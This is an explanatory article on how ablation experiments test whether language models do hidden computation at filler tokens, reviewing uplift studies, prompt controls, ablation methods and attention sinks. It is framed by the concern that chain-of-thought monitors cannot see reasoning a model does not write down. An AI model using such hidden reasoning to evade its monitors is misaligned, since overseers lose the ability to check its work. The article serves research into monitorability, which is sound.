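# What ablation results can and cannot show about hidden computation in language models

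## What it means for a token position to store information or to compute

Large language models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Many do better on hard questions when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Some also do better when only filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 50, separate the question from the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so a reader cannot learn anything from it about a particular one. If accuracy still rises (a gain called uplift), part of the model's work may be hidden computation, which affects the answer but leaves no readable trace in the output text.

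Researchers look for hidden computation by ablation. They remove, replace or cut off the internal activity at chosen places in the model and see whether the answer changes. Neuroscientists reason similarly when they infer the functions of brain regions from lesions, and they have long debated when that inference is sound. If ablation changes the model's answer, something about the ablated place mattered. The model may have computed something there, the place may have held a copy of some information, or the reason may be less interesting.

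Companies that deploy AI agents commonly use a second model to monitor the first, reviewing both its actions and its written reasoning. The monitor cannot read reasoning that the first model does not write down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some have weakened faster than the institute anticipated.

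### Positions, layers and what connects them

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. A token position is one place in the model's input sequence. Each position has its own vector, a list of several thousand numbers known as the residual stream. This vector starts from the token at that position, passes through every layer of the model, and is then used to predict the next token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, write the basic step as h′ = h + δ, where part of a layer reads the vector h and adds an update δ to it.

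Every layer makes two such updates. One comes from attention, the only part of the model that moves information between positions. The model computes a query for each position, and a key and a value for every position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the corresponding value gets in an average. The model multiplies that average by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream of the position with the query. The other update comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that the model applies to each position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets the negative entries to zero and multiplies by another matrix. An MLP can compute something new from the contents of a column, but it can't read other columns.

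The causal mask lets each token position attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) uses the question "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", whose answer is 74 + 6 = 80. At the "tungsten" position, the model can already look up 74, because the words "atomic number of" come before it, but it cannot compute the sum because "carbon" comes later. Filler dots placed after the question can attend to all of it, while dots placed before it can attend to none of it and did not improve performance on the tasks tested in the paper.

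Later tokens cannot change earlier columns, so the model saves each column's keys and values at every layer in a KV cache, and later positions read from it. Anything a filler position contributes to the answer must pass through its cache entries, so the cache is a convenient place for an experimenter to block that contribution.

### Why filler adds room but no depth

In this example, the model has three layers and the prompt is a question followed by two dots and an answer position. The question would normally take up a dozen positions or more, but one column represents it here.

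| | Question | Dot 1 | Dot 2 | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 3 | Q3 | A3 | B3 | Z3 → output |
| After layer 2 | Q2 | A2 | B2 | Z2 |
| After layer 1 | Q1 | A1 | B1 | Z1 |
| Token | Q0 | A0 | B0 | Z0 |

Each cell takes input from the row directly below it, in its own column and the columns to its left. Z3 can take input from Q2, A2, B2 and Z2, while B2 can take input from Q1, A1 and B1. Every route from Q0 to the output moves up one row per step, so the route Q0, A1, B2, Z3 has three steps, and so does Q0, Z1, Z2, Z3, which skips the dots. Adding a hundred more dots would add a hundred columns and thousands of routes, but every route would still have three steps.

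The grid also shows that A3 and B3 do not affect the answer. They could only be used to predict the next token, which the prompt already specifies. A dot therefore has one fewer layer of useful computation than the answer position.

When a model writes out its reasoning, it turns Z3 into a word, and that word enters at the bottom of a new column, where three more layers can work on it. Two passes give six layers in sequence and ten passes give thirty. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down one's working on a scratchpad, where each note becomes input for the next step. However, everything the model carries over this way has to go through tokens that appear in the text. The forum post *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* compares using filler to making a model's layers bigger, and using a chain of thought to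 adding layers.

Complexity theorists have turned the argument into theorems. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that, for transformers with constant numerical precision, every depth has some greater depth at which they can compute functions that the shallower ones cannot, even if both get any polynomial number of filler tokens relative to input length. With that much filler, these transformers can compute everything in AC⁰, the class of functions computed by fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Without filler, they can compute only part of that class. Merrill and Sabharwal, who allow more precision and assume an idealised form of attention, found that fixed-depth transformers with polynomial padding recognise exactly the problems in TC⁰, a class that adds majority-vote gates. *The Expressive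 Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that with polynomially many written steps, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Under standard conjectures, that class is far larger than TC⁰.

These results concern inputs of growing length, so we can conclude little from them about one particular model and one short sum. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, the two open-weight models that Brauer and colleagues studied most closely, have about sixty layers each. That is plenty for two lookups and an addition, and a model of that size can do a good deal of serial work without writing out intermediate steps.

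In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers on a puzzle that suits filler well: deciding whether any three digit strings in a list add up to zero in every digit, modulo 10. In the solution they had in mind, each filler dot attends to one pair of strings and computes their sum. One layer later, it checks for a third string that cancels the sum, and the answer position then checks whether any dot found one. No dot needs another dot's result, so many dots can work in parallel. They also trained models on chains of thought in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones. In eight of nine such runs, nothing the models learned carried over to filler.

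Serial and parallel work are not always easy to separate. One reader commented under the forum post that a model might need more than three layers to finish a step in a single column, but only three if it spreads the step over many dots, which would leave more layers for whatever comes next. The post itself concedes that a serial procedure often has a wasteful parallel version. A model can work out what follows from every possible x and discard most of the results, instead of finding x first. Filler can therefore help with tasks that look serial to a person, but it cannot shorten a chain of steps that needs more layers than the model has and has no shallower version.

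This all assumes a fixed number of layers. A looped transformer runs a block of its layers several times before it produces a token, so it gains depth without writing anything. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as extra workspace and recurrence as extra sequential depth. Press reports attribute such a design to OpenAI's Astra model, according to Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (2026). For such a model, the ceiling is the number of passes through a layer, which may be much larger than the number of layers. Ordinary training also changes how much a model can do below the ceiling. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reasoning without a written chain improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text.

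### Where a value first takes shape

A position computes a value if the value first appears there and goes on to affect the answer. A position stores a value if attention copied the value there from another position. For example, if 80 first appears at a dot and affects the answer, the model computed 80 at that dot. If 74 first appeared at the word "tungsten" and attention copied it to a dot, the dot stores 74.

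In this definition, 80 "first takes shape" at the point where a later layer could use the number directly, without repeating the lookup or the addition. The definition doesn't count the sense in which 80 is present from the start because the words "tungsten" and "carbon" determine it.

One of London and Kanade's constructions includes both positions that store information and positions that compute, side by side in the same stretch of filler. It shows how a transformer can imitate a circuit by assigning some filler positions to the circuit's wires and others to its gates. In one layer, attention copies the values of earlier gates to the wire positions. In the next layer, each gate position combines the values on its incoming wires into a new value. Ablating either kind of position would ruin the output, so an experimenter could not tell from the ruined output alone whether the position was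 a wire or a gate. The construction is a proof device, and nobody has shown that trained models arrange their filler this way.

Trained models sometimes divide storage and computation quite sharply between token positions. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied sums such as A + B + C that a model answers without written steps. They altered Llama-3-8B so that no position could use the particular numbers at other positions during roughly the first half of the layers. After that, only the last position could read the others, and only for two layers. The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the A + B + C problems that the intact model got right. The positions of the three numbers evidently need to do little more than store their contents and pass them on, and the last position can do the addition by itself. The intact model may not always work this way, since it could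 also compute A + B along the way without needing the result. The pattern also has exceptions, such as A − B + C, for which the figure in the same model was 31%.

Even in the clean case, the number positions do more than store information. Mamidanna and colleagues left them free to process their own tokens, for instance to turn the numeral "20" into a usable representation of twenty, which is a kind of computation. Two other borderline cases come up whenever someone applies the definitions.

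Attention can change the values it moves between columns, because it passes them through matrices and averages them. A position that gives equal weight to a column holding 74 and a column holding 6 receives their mean, which is half their sum, provided that averaging the model's representations of two numbers gives a representation of their mean. In London and Kanade's construction, attention adds up the inputs to each gate. A value that reached a position only through attention is therefore not necessarily a copy. One has to check whether the same value existed in any column that the position was reading.

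Looking up a fact is also a computation. The number 74 does not appear in the prompt, so the model has to produce it from its weights. If it does so at a dot, that dot has computed 74, even if the addition happens elsewhere. The claim that "the filler positions compute" is incomplete unless it specifies which value they compute, because a single dot might store 74, compute 6 and play no part in forming 80.

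### Four hypotheses, and relocation

Suppose a model answers 80 when ten dots follow the tungsten question, but gives a wrong answer when we ablate the activity at the dots. Four hypotheses could explain the change. The table shows what each predicts about the dots before the ablation. It also includes the prediction for relocation, a special case of computation.

| Hypothesis | What the dots hold | Where 74, 6 and 80 first take shape |
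|---|---|---|
| Computation | One or more of the three numbers | At least one of them at a dot |
| Storage | Copies of 74 and 6, or of 80 if the end of the question had already yielded it | None at a dot |
| Structural role | Activity that matters but would be the same for gold plus neon | None at a dot |
| Breakage | Possibly nothing of use; the replacement does the damage | No prediction |
| Relocation | The same as under computation | At the dots if there are any, otherwise at the answer position |

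A position plays a structural role if what it does does not depend on the question. For example, it might keep the format or spacing regular, or give attention a harmless place to go. The clearest example is the first token of a prompt. Mamidanna and colleagues found that cutting attention to it severely damaged the model's answers, so they had to leave that connection in place throughout their experiments. But the causal mask lets the first position read only itself, so its column is identical for every question and cannot hold 74 or anything else about tungsten. Removing a position can therefore ruin the answer even when that position contains no information about the problem. Dots come after the question, so this proof does not apply to them, and an experimenter has to rule out a structural role by other means.

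Under breakage, the later layers malfunction because the activity that the experimenter puts in place of the dots' own is unlike anything those layers received in training. The dots may have played no useful part in the answer. *All for One* also illustrates this. It tests several ways of stopping positions from using one another's contents in the early layers, including letting each position attend only to itself and passing the raw input straight up the column. None of these preserved performance over a long run of layers, but replacing the activity with a carefully chosen average preserved it for up to fifteen layers. Anyone who had tried only the cruder methods would have wrongly concluded that positions must exchange information about the particular sum in the early layers. Mamidanna and colleagues think unnatural activity is the most likely reason for the failures, though they add that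 the early layers may also do general work, unrelated to the particular numbers, which the average keeps intact.

Relocation has its own row because a model can compute at the dots without needing them. Suppose the model can answer 80 without any filler, doing all the computation at the end of the question and at the answer position. Given ten dots, it does the same lookups, and perhaps the addition, at the dots, and the answer position reads the result from there. Ablating the dots may then destroy the answer, and an experimenter who infers that the model computes at the dots is right. But the dots gave the model no new ability, because if they are deleted from the prompt, it does the same work at the original positions.

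Brauer and colleagues found signs of this relocation. They used the logit lens, which takes the residual stream partway up a column and converts it into the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. When DeepSeek V3 correctly answered questions like the tungsten-and-carbon one without filler, the sum stood out at the answer position and the two atomic numbers were fainter. When ten dots came first, the first atomic number appeared in the first few dots, the second appeared in later ones, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer position. On a different task, a chain of simple equations, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same layer order as they normally do at the answer position. Brauer and colleagues describe this as the model's ordinary single pass, spread over the available positions. They caution that the comparison is visual and rests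 on a single task. Relocation probably doesn't explain all of their results, since filler also raised accuracy.

Readings like this do not distinguish the hypotheses on their own. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that small classifiers trained on the filler positions of another large model, Qwen3-235B, could recover information about the task. The paper also notes that the model may not use what a classifier can find, and that early activity at those positions might influence later computation without containing any of its results. Even if the model does use the 74 that appears at a dot, the logit lens gives the same reading whether the number was computed there or brought by attention from the column at "tungsten".

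## Measuring whether extra token positions help

The simplest way to ablate filler tokens, such as ten dots, is to delete them from the prompt. An experimenter gives a model the same questions with and without the dots and compares its accuracy. This works on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot see. It also puts no artificial activity into the residual stream, because the model processes both prompts in the normal way. But the comparison is crude, because a drop in accuracy without the dots could have causes other than the loss of computation at their positions.

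### What else changes when the dots go

Removing the dots moves the answer position ten places closer to the question and leaves it fewer positions to attend to. Attention weights add up to one, so any weight the dots received now goes to other tokens. A line that begins "Filler:" and continues with dots may also make the model treat the question as a different sort of text, in which a correct answer is more or less likely to follow.

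Most experiments add a further difference through few-shot examples, which are solved questions placed before the real one to show the model the format. Brauer and colleagues used five examples, each with filler between question and answer, and their instructions told the model how many filler tokens to expect. In the ten-shot tests in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, the filler prompts contain filler in all ten examples and after the real question, while the baseline prompts contain none. The two prompts therefore differ in eleven places. Measuring how much the filler after the real question contributes would also require prompts with filler only in the examples and prompts with filler only after the real question.

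### From no effect to large gains

Early tests found little benefit from extra token positions. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced a model's written reasoning with a row of periods and saw no improvement. According to Pfau and colleagues' summary of results from that period, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. GPT-4 was a partial exception, gaining about ten points on a set of school maths problems but showing no clear gain on three other maths tasks.

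Other researchers trained models to use extra positions. In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal and colleagues (2023) introduced a pause token. According to *Catch Your Breath* (2025), training ignores the model's predictions at the pauses, so the model can use those positions for something else. During fine-tuning, the pauses come between the prompt and the response. According to Brauer and colleagues, models that had pauses from pretraining onwards improved across benchmarks, while adding pauses only in fine-tuning gave mixed results.

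Training with pauses also changes the model's weights, so it is hard to tell how much of such a gain comes from computation at the pauses. In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught small transformers one set of number sequences and then another. With pauses in the second phase, the models learned the new sequences equally well and forgot far less of the old ones, with about a quarter of the loss on the old set. The researchers also fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with equal numbers of pauses in different places. With pauses between prompt and response, as in Goyal's method, the model averaged 50.5% on five maths benchmarks, slightly below the 51.4% for fine-tuning without pauses. With pauses at the ends of reasoning steps, it averaged 53.9%. To credit the positions themselves, researchers need to test the same trained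 model with and without pauses when it answers.

Pfau and colleagues had firmer control because they trained their transformers from scratch on a single puzzle, 3SUM, which involves finding three digit strings that cancel. Their model had 34 million parameters and four layers. On lists of twelve strings, it reached 100% with dots. Models without dots reached 66%, which is close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data. On lists of six, models could learn the task with or without dots. The gap at twelve is good evidence that the extra positions let the model do something it could not do without them.

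The model needed a lot of help to achieve this result. Half of its training sequences contained a written chain of thought that listed the sums of pairs, which can be computed in parallel across the dots. When the researchers trained on dots alone, using lists of fourteen, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. They concluded that language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but that nothing in the architecture prevented it.

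In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported that models had begun to benefit from extra token positions without any special training. He made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer about 900 fairly easy competition maths problems immediately. Accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each problem. Repeating the problem several times raised accuracy by the same amount. Brauer and colleagues cite a larger effect from his later work, in which counting to 300 raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together.

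Two papers from July 2026 extended these results to more models and tasks. The largest gain in Brauer and colleagues' experiments came on small systems of equations, where the prompt defines a few nonsense variables, some in terms of others, and the model has to find a value that takes several steps to work out. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%. On questions that add a number to one remembered fact, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, it rose from 54% to 72%. Dots, numbers and letters worked about equally well on these questions, but accuracy levelled off about ten points lower when the numbers or letters were in scrambled order.

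Accuracy rose much less on questions that need two facts, like the tungsten one. DeepSeek V3 rose from 21.1% to 24.1% and Kimi K2 from 27.3% to 35.6%. Counting filler turned 135 of DeepSeek's 1,500 answers from wrong to right, so it must also have turned many from right to wrong, since the net gain was small. Some answers would change between any two versions of a prompt. Another large open model, Qwen 3 480B, gained four points on a task about the letters in place names and element names but did not improve on addition.

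*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* covers thirteen models. The table gives its results for eight of them when the prompt contains ten examples and the filler is the numbers from 1 to 100. The arithmetic problems have five to seven nested operations, and each multiplication problem is a product of two four-digit numbers.

| Model | Arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
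|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% → 91.7% | 65.7% → 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

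Whether a model benefits depends heavily on the task. Kimi K2.5 gains nothing on nested arithmetic here, but Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised its score on systems of equations from 31% to 46%. None of the open-weight models improves noticeably on nested arithmetic, which most of them can rarely do without writing out steps. GPT-5.5 has almost no room to improve on either task, so testing newer models this way will require harder problems. The thirty-point jump for Opus 4.6 has another explanation, discussed below.

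### Controls that only need the prompt

The most useful of these controls is to put the filler before the question. This keeps the prompt's length and wording the same, but the filler positions no longer have access to the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on arithmetic. Putting the same filler before the question changed accuracy by +1.6 and −1.6 points, respectively. So Opus 4.5 does not benefit from prompt length alone. However, moving the filler to the front also brings the answer position back next to the question. Keeping the filler after the question while blocking its access to the question requires intervening inside the model.

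The model might also improve because the instructions mention extra space for the problem. Removing that hint made almost no difference to Opus 4.5, which scored 80.8% on multiplication without it and 80.7% with it.

Another check is to compare different kinds of filler, which should all help about equally if only the number of extra token positions matters. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* tests seventeen kinds, including Fibonacci numbers, animal names, US states and random tokens. On multiplication with Qwen3-235B, the best and worst kinds in zero-shot prompts swapped places when the prompt included five or ten examples. Random numbers and the digits of pi, for instance, were among the most damaging kinds in zero-shot prompts but among the best with examples. With about 100 filler tokens, the standard deviation of the effect across the seventeen kinds was 5.2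 points in zero-shot prompts and 1.2 points with ten examples.

A model may plausibly mistake an unexplained string of random digits after a multiplication problem for part of the problem, or for the start of an answer, until examples show that the digits can be ignored. That would explain the harm in zero-shot prompts and the narrower spread with examples, but not why the order reverses. A result for one kind of filler in one style of prompt is weak evidence about the others. The table shows no gain for Qwen3-235B on multiplication, but it would have shown a small one with several other kinds of filler.

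Comparisons between kinds of filler also need equal numbers of token positions, which equal numbers of items do not guarantee. Brauer and colleagues count dots, numbers or letters. They note that a dot takes one token in their prompts while a number such as 5 takes two, so fifty numbers occupy about twice as many positions as fifty dots. The seventeen-way comparison avoids this problem by adjusting each sequence to approximately the same token count under the tested model's tokenizer.

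### When the model does not follow the rules

The comparison assumes that the model does not reason in words. Some models reason in words anyway, especially on hard problems, and experimenters usually discard those outputs. The remaining problems are easier on average, so accuracy rises even if the filler does not help.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* gives figures for estimating the size of this effect. When Opus 4.5 had to write the counting filler itself, it reasoned in words in 61% of its outputs on nested arithmetic and scored 67.4% on the rest. When the experimenters supplied the beginning of its reply, up to and including "Answer:", it reasoned in words in only 0.3% of outputs and scored 57.0%. The difference of about ten points is nearly as large as the whole uplift in the table. Opus 4.6 does not let users supply the beginning of a reply, and about 90%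 of its outputs in the filler condition contained reasoning. Its score with filler therefore comes from the small fraction of problems it answered without written reasoning. The reported margins of error suggest that the baseline also leaves out many problems, though fewer, so the thirty-point gain is a difference between scores on two different selections of problems.

The Kimi K2.5 results have a milder version of the same problem. Brauer and colleagues asked the model to produce filler without reasoning in words, and it complied in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8% with 25 numbers as filler. If the model failed to comply mainly on harder problems, the 45.8% is too high. Accuracy rose by a similar amount when the researchers wrote the filler, which provides a check on that figure.

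Filler can also disrupt the format of the answer. With ten examples and no filler, Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems. With animal names, fruits, colours or the NATO alphabet as filler, it solved almost none, because it produced long outputs instead of short answers. Filler that was only a quarter animal names was enough to cause this, while Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points. An experimenter who looked only at the scores might wrongly conclude that animal names interfere with hidden arithmetic. The same model scored 99.3% on the same problems without filler when the researchers used a commercial service instead of running it themselves. This change in how the model was served raised the baseline by more than most of the uplifts in the table.

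Placement can cause a similar failure. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, found that filler before the word "Answer:" could help, while filler after it hurt, because a model tends to continue a row of spaces with more spaces. The amount of filler also matters. On a multiple-choice science test, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.1% with 512 spaces but fell to 25.7%, about what guessing would give, with 2,048.

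Jang and colleagues found the largest gain, 12.4 points, in their smallest model, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters. That figure is the best result across six kinds of filler at several lengths, so it is probably somewhat inflated, but on the science test the model improved at every length from 16 to 256 spaces. They think the extra positions make up for the model's limited capacity. But they scored these tests by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, and a small model in a zero-shot prompt may be bad at turning what it knows into a letter. The spaces might help it do that without helping it solve the problem.

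### A gain without the tokens

In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) propose that the extra positions help without computing anything about the question. They inserted a string of slashes between the system prompt and the question, so the slash positions could not attend to the question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 72.4% to 75.0%.

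Their explanation starts in the first layer, where the slashes take a little attention away from the meaningful tokens. Since all slashes are alike, they also add nearly the same vector to each position that attends to them. If the original attention output is a, the new output is roughly λa + b, where λ is slightly below one and b comes from the slashes. After this shift, fewer values inside the first layer's MLP lie close to zero. Shi and colleagues found that digits and mathematical operators have an unusually large share of near-zero values, and they suggest that the shift makes the model represent these tokens more strongly.

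They then left out the slashes and directly moved some of the near-zero values further from zero. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 73.4%, compared with 75.0% for the slashes. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from a baseline of 43.0% to 44.9% with the slashes and 45.8% with the direct change. So a gain of this size can occur without extra positions in the prompt. The slashes may still work by a different mechanism, since two different changes can each add a couple of points. The direct method also has settings that the researchers had to choose, and poor choices lower accuracy.

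The account fits poorly with the larger gains from 2026. It predicts that filler should help when it comes before the question, but filler placed there did not help Opus 4.5 or the models that Brauer and colleagues tested. When Shi and colleagues put their tokens at the end of the input, accuracy fell to zero because the models repeated the tokens, so their experiments provide little evidence about filler there. Still, something like their account may apply in certain settings. With Qwen3-235B and zero-shot multiplication, the gain from counting filler remained even when the experimenters blocked the filler from attending to any earlier text, so question-specific computation at those positions cannot have produced the gain.

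### Why uplift does not settle where the model computes

A gain that remains after every control above is still not sufficient evidence that the model computes anything at the filler. Accuracy on the tungsten question could rise because the model computes 80 at the dots. It could also rise if the dots only store 74 and 6, and the model can retrieve the two numbers at the answer position more easily from the dots than from the words of the question.

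A model can also do hidden computation at filler tokens, such as dots, without any measured gain in accuracy. If it already answers nearly every question correctly, it has little room to improve. Filler may also help on some questions and distract the model on others, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. In a case of relocation, the model does the same work at other positions once the dots are deleted, so accuracy stays the same even if all of that work had been happening at the dots.

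Pfau and colleagues tested a case where filler was available but unnecessary. They trained a model with filler dots on an easy version of 3SUM, which a similar model could solve without filler. They then kept only some of the dots and retrained the last attention layer to answer from those. The model reached 100% accuracy with only 2% of the dots. On the harder version, accuracy kept rising as more dots became available, and it took about 60% of them to reach 98%.

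## Choosing what replaces the removed activations

An experimenter with access to the model's internals can leave the filler dots in the prompt and change only the activity at those positions. Later layers still read from those positions, so the experimenter has to put something in place of the original activity. The choice of replacement determines what the experiment tests. A bad choice can cause large effects unrelated to the question the model was answering.

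### The common interventions

Let a(x) be the activations at the chosen positions and layers when the model processes prompt x. Let f(x, v) be the model's output when v replaces a(x), so the output without ablation is f(x, a(x)). Most ablations differ only in their choice of v.

- **Zero ablation:** v = 0.
- **Mean ablation:** v is the average of a(x′) over many prompts x′.
- **Resample ablation:** v = a(x′), where x′ is another prompt, called the donor, picked at random.
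- **Noise ablation:** v = a(x) + ε, where ε is random noise. Experimenters often add the noise at the very bottom of the column, to the vector that represents the token.
- **Optimal ablation:** v = a\*, the constant that minimises the average of L(f(x, a\*), f(x, a(x))) over prompts, where L measures how far the ablated output is from the intact one.

Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They find a\* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. In zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation, v does not depend on x, so the replaced activations contain no information about the current prompt. Adding noise removes only some of that information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that noise only slightly weaker than the usual level can let the model recover the right answer.

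If the experimenter chooses a donor that differs from the target prompt in a known way, the intervention is a transplant, also called activation patching or counterfactual ablation. In a KV-cache transplant, the donor's saved keys and values replace the target's at the chosen positions, usually at every layer.

Attention masking changes connections between positions instead of replacing activations. If position i gives weight Aᵢⱼ to position j, masking a set of positions B sets Aᵢⱼ to zero for every j in B and divides the other weights by 1 − Σ_{j∈B} Aᵢⱼ so that they add up to one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) distinguishes hard interventions, which fix a variable at a value, from soft ones, which change the rule that computes it. Masking is soft, so the output at position i still depends on the positions that remain unmasked.

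### A toy margin

The margin is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. Suppose the margin is c + s − 2, where the chosen position contributes c + s and the rest of the model contributes −2. The support c is 3 on every prompt. The question-specific signal s is +1 on this prompt, −1 on the donor prompt and 0 on average.

| Intervention | What the position supplies | Margin |
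|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 1 | 2 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 |
| Mean ablation | 3 + 0 | 1 |
| Resample ablation with this donor | 3 − 1 | 0 |

Zeroing flips the answer because it removes the position's constant support as well as its signal about the question. Mean ablation removes the signal but keeps the constant support, and the model still answers correctly with a margin of 1. If the position had no signal at all, the intact margin would be 1 and zeroing would still reduce it to −2, so the flip does not show that the position held something essential about the question.

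The results are more informative together than alone. The intact and mean-ablated margins differ by 1, which is the signal, and the mean-ablated and zeroed margins differ by 3, which is the constant. This arithmetic works because the contributions add up, which is only roughly true in a real network. It also requires measuring the margin, since accuracy would not change here when the signal is removed.

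In the same example, if we measure L as the squared difference in margins, the optimal constant is 3, the same as the mean. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 leaves the average margin at 2 but flips the answer about a quarter of the time, even though the signal is still present.

Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the prompts used to compute the average, so its effect depends on which prompts are used. If they all ask for the sum of two atomic numbers, the information that the question is about atomic numbers is preserved, but if they come from ordinary web text, that information is removed too. When the filler is a row of dots, each dot also needs its own average, because activations at the first and tenth dots may differ for reasons unrelated to the question.

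### Attention sinks

Real models have constants like c, and some are very large. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few numbers in the residual stream can be thousands of times larger than a typical one. LLaMA2-7B has at most four of these massive activations. They occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and their values hardly vary from one text to another.

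The researchers set those four numbers to zero once, after the second layer, and let the model continue normally. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69.0% to 36.8%, and its ability to predict ordinary text collapsed. When they set the numbers to their averages instead, accuracy was 68.9%. Zeroing four numbers of typical size did no harm. So the model depends heavily on the original four numbers for something that is the same in every text.

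Massive activations draw attention to the token positions where they occur. An attention head (one of several units in each layer that compute attention in parallel) must put its attention somewhere, even when it has no useful information to move. A position that attracts this spare attention is called an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces part of the effect to the keys. Zeroing the three columns of the key weights that read the massive activations weakened the sink, while zeroing three random columns had almost no effect.

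Zeroing a sink can therefore break the model without removing any information about the question. Sinks can also distort a search for important components. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked attention heads by the damage from ablating them, and had to filter out many of the top heads because they attended to the first token from every position.

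Filler dots can become sinks themselves. In LLaMA2-7B the first full stop is a sink, and in a short prompt without examples that could be the first filler dot. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B the massive activation sits at the first full stop unless the prompt begins with the special start-of-text token, in which case it sits at that token. Leaving out the token could therefore turn a filler dot into a sink. It can also make the model worse at predicting text, as *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports for Gemma models.

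Long rows of dots carry a further risk, because the model may process them like the first token of a text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that the first attention layer marks the first token, and that a neuron in a later layer responds to the mark by making that token's activations very large. But the first layer distinguishes poorly between a lone token and a long run of identical ones. As the run grows, the text before it gets less of the attention, and the repeated token's representation approaches the one it would have at the start of a text. The model then marks the repeated tokens too. Many of the demonstrations used hundreds of repeats, so ten dots may be too few to cause this, but some filler experiments use hundreds of tokens. Using counting as filler avoids exact repetition, but the researchers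 also triggered the effect with tokens that were only similar.

Whether zeroing a sink does damage depends on which part of it the experimenter zeroes. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied two kinds of sink in vision transformers. In the first, the sink's value is close to zero, so a head can attend to it and add almost nothing. Zeroing that value changed little, but removing attention to the sink did much more damage, presumably because the head's attention then went to columns with real content. In the second, the sink adds a substantial vector to many columns, and both zeroing its value and removing attention to it had large effects. Replacing its value with a sink value from another image did much less harm than replacing it with an ordinary value, which suggests that the sink's contribution was mostly the same for every image.

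These models process images and have no causal mask, so the proportions may differ in language models. But the experiment shows that zeroing values and masking attention are different tests, even though both seem to remove a position. It also helps explain the collapse of LLaMA2-7B. Zeroing massive activations in the residual stream changes the keys as well as the values, so attention no longer follows the pattern that later layers depend on.

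### Missing information and wrong information

In the toy example, mean ablation removes the signal, while the donor replaces it with an opposite one. Li and Janson call the loss of information about the prompt "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". Spoofing can make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or give it a contradictory mixture of information that never occurred in training.

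Optimal ablation replaces a component's activation with the constant that does the least damage on average. This is meant to minimize spoofing, which is damage caused by the inserted value rather than by the loss of information. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete everything the component held about the prompt. Resampling amounts to drawing a constant at random, so its average damage cannot be lower than that of the best constant. If any of the other three methods does more damage than optimal ablation, the excess must come from the values it inserted.

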